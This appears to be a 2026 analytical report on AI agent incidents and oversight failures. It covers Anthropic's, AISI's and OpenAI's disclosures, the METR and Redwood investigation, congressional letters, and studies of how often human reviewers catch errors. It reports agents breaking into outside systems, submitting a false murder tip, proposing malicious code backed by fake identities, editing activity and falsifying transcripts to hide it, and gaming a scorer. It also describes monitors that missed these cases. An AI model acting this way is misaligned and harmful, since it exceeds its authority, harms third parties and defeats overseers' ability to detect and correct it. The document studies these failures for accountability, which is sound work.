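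The encouraging finding from July also weakened. When staff replayed the newest model's run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic now thinks the original good ending may have been luck. In July, it had therefore judged a model's conduct partly by how one run turned out, which is outcome bias.

People had also set up the test badly for that model. The environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, which made the task impossible, and the model had no approved way to give up. In another experiment, staff told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model then quit within four turns of finding the target gone.

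The September explanation adds to the July one without replacing it, since Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But it gives overseers less reason to rely on a model's own account of what it is doing. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had come to much the same view when they read the same reasoning in July. The monitors that block actions as they happen did catch these behaviours reliably, but the developers already knew what the incidents looked like, as was also the case with OpenAI's monitoring.

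Other AI models graded many of these experiments, and staff could not check every grade. Anthropic has more confidence in the comparisons than in any single percentage. It blames the July error on its wish to disclose quickly, and a week was very little time. But it also chose the explanation that reflected better on its product, and it could have published the facts that week and left the cause open, as the staged reports that Sidhu and colleagues propose would allow.

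### Correct warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's models learn partly by practising on large numbers of tasks, and a badly designed task can reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect tasks, and a person decides whether each one stays. In its August document, Anthropic also reports that in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

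The company does not give a number, but it says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were arising faster than staff could fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which will help only if reviewers have time to apply them.

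Anthropic suspected that flaws like these had contributed to the intrusions. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and in simulations that model attacked outside systems. Its ordinary models did not go as far. The experiment shows that training on many flawed tasks can produce this conduct. It does not show that a few wrongly dismissed flags did, and nobody has linked those dismissals to the harm. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no single root cause, and that biased reasoning had not become more common during training.

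Staff had handled an earlier sign of trouble better. In February, they noticed that one model was learning to game its training and reverted to a version from before this began, losing three days' work.

### What the first search missed

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the runs with possible internet access and didn't check that its list was complete, but the agent had missed a set of them. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is to review the incidents independently. The records showed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which took place in January and went unnoticed for about seven months.

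Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then examined more closely. The search found the same four intrusions and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four known cases again is a fairly weak test of the search. A search that catches only 75% of intrusions would still find all four about 32% of the time, and whoever designed this search knew what those four looked like. The search was large enough that many serious cases are unlikely to remain in those records. It provides much less evidence about milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed a batch of those in October.

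### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and performing them on web pages chosen at random. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form and claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description.

In ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic says the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote the list had thought about harm, but a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers foresee, and people who let software pick pages at random cannot know what the forms on those pages are for. They could have forbidden the model to submit anything,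 or had it practise on saved copies of the pages. Either would have made the exercise less realistic, but that loss looks small compared with a false tip in a murder case.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic did not know about the tip for nearly all of that time, but its nine-day wait after discovering it is still hard to explain, because the company took only three days to notify the victims of the July intrusions. It may have been preparing several notices together, since Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it briefed the White House on the cases involving government bodies and informed each agency.

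The police site had marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic accurately said the October incidents had "minimal real-world impact". But that outcome depended on a filter Anthropic did not control, and officials did not explain why it caught the message. Even if detectives had seen the tip and spent a week looking for the witness, the people who wrote the instructions would still have made the same decision beforehand.

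The October disclosure divided the incidents into four groups: models exploited basic coding flaws, submitted forms, avoided requirements for tokens or fees, or got around other limits. Anthropic described most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction blocked the model. It resulted from a gap in the instructions, which training a model to be less persistent would not close.

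*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that these cases came out of a review that began in July. Anthropic was therefore looking through its records within days of the tip, but took more than two months to reach it. It then shut down the process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

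### A risk AISI had accepted for weaker models

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, so it also ran the models with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

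That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. This rate could mislead, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

On the morning of 28 July, a security tool flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping tests after their alert of 19 July, though their job was harder because they did not yet know which tests were involved.

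The hour covers only the response to the alert. The agents had been active since Saturday 25 July, and the alert came on a Tuesday. General security monitoring raised it, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself.

AISI's most useful admission concerns an old decision to allow open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, "but we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Suppose an older model caused an incident in one run out of 10,000. The chance of at least one incident in 122 runs would be about 1.2%, which a sensible overseer might accept for a realistic test. At the rate AISI actually saw, roughly one run in 12, at least one incident in 122 runs is almost certain. The permission stayed the same while the models changed, and a permission can carry over to a new model without anyone making a new decision.

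In AISI's defence, open access was common practice in such tests, and AISI had never before seen an agent try to deceive real people in this way. The setup also contributed to the misbehaviour, because in some runs a faulty prompt gave the agent the impression that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

Even so, the regret looks well founded and not just a product of hindsight. AISI measures how quickly models' abilities are growing, so few organisations had better evidence that the old judgement was out of date. It says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests it knew the alternative well. And OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion four days before the first of these actions.

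There was also a more specific warning. Anthropic had identified the intrusion by Mythos 5 on 24 July, the day before the same model's agents began misbehaving at AISI. According to its published timeline, Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The timeline does not mention other testers. A call to AISI on 24 July might have prevented the episode, and one on 27 July could have ended it a day sooner. One day is very little time to work out who else needs to know, but the warnings from Davis-Besse and from the United Airlines crew near Dulles also failed to reach the next organisation at risk, even though there were months or weeks to pass them on.

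AISI will now require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It would help if each justification expired when a new model arrived, because a written reason can go out of date just as the old judgement did. AISI is also building monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test.

### The maintainer who refused

The malicious code reached someone outside AISI. Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, which maintainers approve or reject. In the most serious case, an agent researched a project's maintainers, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and created fake identities to press for its approval. A maintainer spotted the problem and rejected the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public who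 suspected the code examined it only inside an isolated environment.

This is one of the few clear cases on record from 2026 in which a person stopped an agent's harmful action before it took effect. The maintainer was well placed to do so because the code stayed out of the project until someone approved it. Doing nothing was therefore safe, whereas at AISI it let the agents carry on. Refusing also risked little harm, since an honest contributor could revise the change and try again. And the maintainer could inspect the code directly instead of relying on what the agent and its invented supporters said about it. Anthropic's monitor failed because it relied on what the Mythos 5 model wrote in its reasoning.

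AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and does not treat the refusal as proof that the system works. One refusal is not enough to estimate a catch rate, and a busier maintainer might have trusted the fake supporters. AISI had also left part of its own oversight to the maintainer, a stranger who did not know this and had not agreed to take part in a test of hacking agents.

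### Alerts, searches and outside tips

The incidents came to light in different ways, and the delays varied enormously.

| Incident | How it came to light | Time from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in AISI's tests | A live alert, then a review of all 122 runs | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months |
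| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | Staff gathering records for an outside reviewer | About 7 months |
| The false police tip | A review of old records | 72 days |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | The testing partner uncovered it | Not disclosed |

A live alert is by far the fastest way to find an incident, but it works only if an agent does something the tool is built to detect. At AISI, the alert led staff to one run, and they found the other incidents by reading the remaining runs. If that agent had sent its data over an ordinary connection, the attempt on the software project might have continued for days. AISI's earlier tests had open access and the same general monitoring, so AISI is auditing them for incidents that never triggered an alert.

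Searching old records can find those, if someone has kept the records and knows what to look for. Anthropic found more each time it looked further: three intrusions, then a fourth, then the milder October cases. The later finds were mostly less serious, which is consistent with the worst incidents now being known. The pattern also suggests that minor incidents remain undiscovered, particularly in ordinary tasks on the live web, where an unwanted form submission looks much like a wanted one.

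Outsiders are the least dependable source of information about these incidents. Irregular uncovered the case involving OpenAI's models, but it was running the test and had the records. Those affected mostly noticed nothing. The two companies that Anthropic first reached had not detected the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic. An AI company that waited for complaints would have missed all of these incidents. Anthropic has urged other laboratories to search their own records. Until a laboratory does so, its having reported no incidents is very little evidence that it has had none.

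## Outside investigations of AI incidents and the access they had, 2026

Anthropic searched its own records, explained what it found and later corrected the explanation. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own staff's decisions. Someone outside the company has to examine the same evidence to know whether such accounts are complete, and in 2026 outsiders could do that only with the company's permission.

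In July and August, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spend six days at its offices investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The researchers produced the most detailed public account of what the agents did. They did not assess what OpenAI's staff did because the agreed terms excluded it.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' arrangement with OpenAI in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood and was on contract to METR. OpenAI planned one two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July, and then invited the team back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free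 credits to run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the team read came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the misconduct.

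The agreement ruled out any judgement on OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The team also could not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern or how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a high-level description of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also withheld some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked a gap. They edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI commented on drafts.

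### Were the records complete?

A company that controls the evidence can mislead investigators, deliberately or by accident, by handing over an unrepresentative part of it. During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion.

The investigators also had a copy of the agents' message board to compare with the transcripts. They drew a random sample of messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They identified the writer for three of 15 messages related to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

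The team had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI had decided to keep using the existing set because assembling more would take much longer. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their data.

The extra visits changed the findings. The team did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 of their own transcripts. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, but if the team had written its report after the planned two days, it would have treated those transcripts as accurate records.

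Cross-checking sources like this would help in almost any review, including one where the company is honest but careless. But OpenAI supplied both sources, so the check can't reveal anything missing from both.

### Using a participant to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

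The model made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also understated misconduct. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had the model review the case again, it replied that the first summary may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

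GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They suspected that it judged the agents' deceptions too leniently and perhaps rated their teamwork too highly. Their finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people rests largely on the model's searches, so that finding deserves less confidence than the count of messages. Having another developer's model reread a sample would have been a useful check.

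The investigators could not run the unreleased model that made up the other 95% or so. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented replays like those that changed Anthropic's mind about its own incidents. Wijk and colleagues therefore had little evidence of the main model's motives except its written reasoning.

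### What the investigation added

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, far more than outsiders had realised. The investigators also found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that the publication, like most coverage, had told readers the agents wanted the answers.

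The investigators also described the instructions researchers gave the agents, which Forlini had noticed were missing from OpenAI's report. They did not print the text, but reported that it clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness in its target, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The test's creators estimate that the specified weakness cannot be exploited in 30% to 40% of the targets, so the staff who set up the test had given many agents an impossible task.

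One search found between three and six agents that considered warning a person about what was going on, but none of them warned anyone. OpenAI's staff had to rely on their own alerts.

### The decisions left out

The official dates included the two staff decisions that matter most. On-call staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop, and OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. But none of the seven questions was about staff, and the interviews dealt with the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The investigators gave the restart one sentence in their chronology, writing that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" without stating who approved it or on what evidence.

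The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. For anyone studying human oversight, the advice given on 27 June was a critical step, though OpenAI's assurance may well be true of the agents' own steps.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that outside evaluators' remit should include the company's decisions, and that evaluators should keep their access even if their conclusions are unwelcome. Singh also proposes that any restart need approval from OpenAI's safety team, which would record the evidence and reasons for its decision. Without such a record, even an investigator with full access would have to rely on people's memories, which hindsight distorts.

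The investigators also left out the question of a wider pattern, an omission that soon proved important. Within two weeks of their report, OpenAI confirmed that other OpenAI agents had taken over a little-used German programming wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that this went on for roughly two months and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

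### Was it independent?

In a letter to OpenAI, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, dismissed the investigation as "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access (Casar, 2026). Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have days to read thousands of pages. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR get access only at the company's discretion, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply before it stops inviting them.

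The investigators were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and wrote that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions about the seven questions.

In OpenAI's defence, Platformer pointed out that the company did not have to publish this much detail. No US law required it to disclose the incident or admit investigators. OpenAI also gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice extended their visit to fix problems they had raised. Wildeford's comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it. Investigators with more power could still examine it if OpenAI keeps it.

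OpenAI did more than the law required, which mostly shows how little the law required. This doesn't affect whether the findings are reliable. Those on the agents' conduct look fairly reliable because they embarrassed the company, and the team tested whether its data was complete and published its own errors. OpenAI's influence was greatest over what the team could ask. By contrast, Cruise's law firm could ask staff what they had known and decided, but it was less independent because it worked for the company under investigation.

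Krueger wants dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they need. That would help with the interviews, but 30 people working full time would still need about a year to read the transcripts, even on the low estimate above. Any investigation on this scale will need AI to do much of the reading.

### What the Safety Board could have demanded

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, doesn't need a company to invite it. Federal law lets it subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Its staff can enter an accident site and inspect related records and equipment. The Board also decides what to ask, so its report on Tempe could cover Uber's staffing, its unused recordings of drivers and its lack of a safety department.

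The companies still take part. Under the Board's party system, organisations whose staff or products were involved may supply technical experts to help establish the facts, but not lawyers or insurers. A company can propose conclusions, but the Board writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. The Board can also remove a company that breaks the rules. At OpenAI, the company had the power to exclude the investigators.

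The Board publishes its final reports and much of the evidence behind them. It can disclose a trade secret if public health and safety require it, after giving the owner a chance to comment. OpenAI, by contrast, made the decisions about its own intellectual property, which it cited as the reason for most of the redactions the investigators marked.

To encourage candour, Congress barred the use of the Board's analysis and its conclusion about the cause in civil lawsuits for damages, but litigants can still use its investigators' factual reports. The bar does not prevent prosecution, as the Uber driver's case shows. No similar rule covers METR's report, so a company facing lawsuits has a reason to keep an investigation's questions narrow.

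The Board also depends on what companies know. Volvo ran the simulations that showed how well its own emergency brakes would have performed in Tempe, and the Board had no independent simulations to compare them with. The Board took 20 months to report on Tempe, whereas METR and Redwood published about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An AI inquiry lasting 20 months might explain models that are no longer in use, though its findings about how staff handle alerts would probably stay relevant longer.

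Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal investigative body with the authority to compel documents and testimony, staff able to examine AI systems, and the option of working with groups like METR. They note that several state attorneys general are interested in the Hugging Face incident, but that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. The new body would also need the power to order companies to preserve evidence immediately, since they may otherwise delete their logs on schedule.

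### METR's proposal

METR published a plan for investigations on 28 July, the day before its staff arrived at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Under the plan, AI companies would keep a systematic log of cases in which agents acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. METR had documented 44 cases across four companies in a report that May.

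The investigators would look at what the model did and then at why. They could run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would have access to complete transcripts, and would interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same conduct. They might also train a version of the model without a particular part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones first to give the public basic facts.

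At OpenAI, the team could pursue only some of this plan. The table lists the plan's main questions about the model and shows whether the August investigation covered them. The last column, which is not part of METR's plan, gives a parallel question about the overseers.

| Question about the model | In scope at OpenAI? | Parallel question about the overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and in what conditions? | Yes | Who was on duty, and what else were they handling? |
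| How did its reasoning change during the incident? | Yes | What did staff believe each time they let the test run? |
| Did it deceive people or work with other copies? | Yes | Whom did staff tell about what they had found? |
| Would it have done worse in other circumstances? | No | Would another competent team have made the same choice? |
| Did training reward this behaviour? | No | Had earlier false alarms or deadlines taught staff to dismiss alerts? |
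| Would the planned fixes remove the cause? | No | Would the new rules have changed the decision? |

Some of METR's questions touch on human choices, such as which safeguards were active, but none of those The Decoder lists is about who saw a warning, what that person understood or who had the power to stop the tests. The omission reflects METR's choice of subject, since it studies how models behave and its proposal is explicitly about the "propensities" of AI. Still, "root cause" is a misleading name, because training may explain why the agents looked for a way out, but not why OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise. The access METR wants already includes interviews with staff, so it would also serve an inquiry into the human decisions.

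Longer visits are possible when a company agrees. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found new weaknesses. OpenAI had excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, among other subjects, from the August investigation. But the October work tested a monitoring system, whereas the responders made their June decision after a tool had already raised an alert.

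### Questions from Congress

Twenty-two members of Congress put 17 questions to Anthropic about the intrusions by its models, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) on 10 August. They asked when the company could have halted each incident, whether anyone had warned it, whether it was monitoring the models at the time, and what rules it had for informing its leaders.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September Casar (2026) wrote back that the company had not fully answered most of the questions and had not released the logs. He still wanted to know how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned of such an incident. He also asked again whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular, which built the tests, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone,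 was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He gave Anthropic until 15 September to respond.

How to judge the case depends on whether anyone was responsible for reading the logs and saw the traffic. If nobody was responsible, Anthropic and Irregular had failed to assign an overseer. If someone was and saw the traffic, there was also a decision to let the tests continue, and a reviewer could ask what that person knew.

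Anthropic has since answered some of Casar's points in public. It found a fourth intrusion, so the first three were not the only ones, and it published the results of experiments it had only mentioned in its August reply. Using only published documents, the members had also spotted the weakness in Anthropic's first explanation that the company conceded in September. In their letter, they cited Anthropic's own finding that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what actually drives the model.

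Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's failure to take more drastic action "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details. According to CyberScoop, he asked OpenAI to provide, by 1 October, internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions. Those records could show why the tests restarted. Another Senate letter, reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information it gave METR and Redwood.

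A company can decline to answer a letter, even one from a senator, but refusing a committee's subpoena is much harder. To issue a subpoena, the committee must first vote for it or authorise its chair to issue it.

Bills in Congress would make some outside access compulsory. Singh reports that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's provision for mandatory independent verification, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further and would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither was law as of 4 December. An evaluator already working inside a company might see a dismissed alert the same day, while the people involved still remember their reasons. But checking a company's safeguards is a different job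 from reconstructing a decision that went wrong, so a law would also have to assign someone to reconstruct those decisions.

### The school in Minab

Military secrecy can deny outsiders all access to the evidence. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

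These explanations describe different failures, though all three could be true of the same strike. If the intelligence was out of date, the people who approved the strike may have checked it carefully and still been misled, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. If warnings were ignored, somebody knew better but could not reach or persuade the people deciding. Relying too much on AI would be automation bias.

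A reviewer would need to know what the approvers saw, who had warned whom, and how long they had to decide. The reviewer couldn't work out that time from the pace of the strikes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have shared the work, and planners may have examined some targets weeks earlier.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

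Even if Amodei's first statement is correct, it shows only that there was an overseer, as there was in both Patriot shootdowns. His second statement means that the developer could not say whether its own model needed investigating. The Pentagon can find out, but it is also the organisation under review, and it had not released its findings by 26 November.

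## How often overseers catch errors, from benefit fraud software to AI agents

Incident reports show how oversight fails but not how often, because investigators write them after something has gone wrong. Suppose AI agents propose 100 harmful actions and a human reviewer sees each one. If reviewers catch 90% of them, 10 become incidents, compared with 90 if reviewers catch only 10%. In both cases, every incident report would describe a harmful action that a person approved, so a reader of either set could conclude that human approval is worthless.

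Incident counts alone do not show how often overseers catch errors. Ten incidents could occur when reviewers stop 90 of 100 harmful actions, or when they stop only one of 11. Successes seldom leave a record. The maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code is known only because the UK AI Security Institute went back through that agent's activity.

Researchers who plant errors themselves can count both the errors that overseers catch and the ones they miss. Occasionally a government reopens so many old decisions that its figures are nearly as complete.

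### Michigan's 62,784 fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of 22,427 cases found a 93% error rate in those the software had decided alone.

The state finished a larger review that August. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two groups.

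| Who handled the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The second group's error rate was about half the first's, but investigators may not account for all of the difference, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random. If the software sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, the second group would have contained fewer errors before anyone looked at it. The review also left out 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), describes the second group as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean a thorough inquiry or a quick look.

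Investigators could not have caught some of the errors that led to reversals. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the staff-handled findings. In 72% of those, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in one month and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An investigator who applied the same rule as the software would have confirmed the same wrong answer.

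Another 15% of reversals were based on new information from the claimant, and 7.5% on information that arrived after the decision. In 5%, the agency found that it had not overpaid the person at all. Investigators probably had the best chance of noticing this kind of mistake.

The state's figures still do not give a catch rate, because the review covered only people the agency had penalised. It left out everyone an investigator had cleared, and those cases include the errors that investigators caught. About 12,650 of the staff-handled findings survived the review. If investigators never cleared a guilty person, the catch rate depends on how often the software was wrong in the cases it referred to them. If it was wrong in 85% of them, as it was in the cases it decided alone, the 12,650 findings would be the correct 15% of about 84,300 referrals, and investigators would have caught 86% of the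 errors. If it was wrong in only half, they would have caught 21%. The number of people investigators cleared would narrow this range a great deal, but the state did not publish it with the results.

The agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. The change was sensible, but the wage rule shows why it could not be enough.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

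In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what most of them ask. People defer to bad advice from algorithms, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

He therefore concluded that if people cannot correct a faulty algorithm, a rule requiring them to oversee it protects nobody and makes the algorithm easier to adopt. An agency can answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, when it would otherwise have to defend the software. If the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

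Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how an organisation can keep "nominal human oversight" while gradually losing the capacity to question what the machine recommends. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how often this happens.

The strongest reply is that Green's evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. Gaube and colleagues concede that overseers can easily fail, introduce their own errors and give a false impression of control, and that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. But they define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation can test and improve. Removing the person also leaves the faulty software in place. Michigan's fraud findings were worse when no investigator had handled them, though they were bad even when one had.

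Which argument is stronger depends on whether the agency would run the software without the promise of oversight. If it would, even a mediocre reviewer may prevent some harm. But if legislators or managers accept the software because of that promise, a mediocre reviewer may do more harm than good.

Both positions require evidence that the specific people overseeing a system can catch its errors. Green wants agencies to produce that evidence before they adopt the system, and also to justify using an algorithm at all. He is right about the timing, as Michigan's experience shows. The state finished counting its errors two years after it had stopped letting the software decide alone, and by then it owed residents more than $20.8 million in refunds.

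### Experiments with known errors

Three experiments from 2026 tested whether people supervising AI agents would catch errors that the researchers already knew about. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had a usable result.

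In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, but often with a test that could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the code was meant to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not see what it meant. When they missed a defect, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

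After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often in the second round, but they recognised more defects when they did check. Practice may account for some of the gain. Participants also seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, though only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure is based on just six people.

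In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were needed to fulfill the participant's requests, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and wrongly blocked 6% of the required ones.

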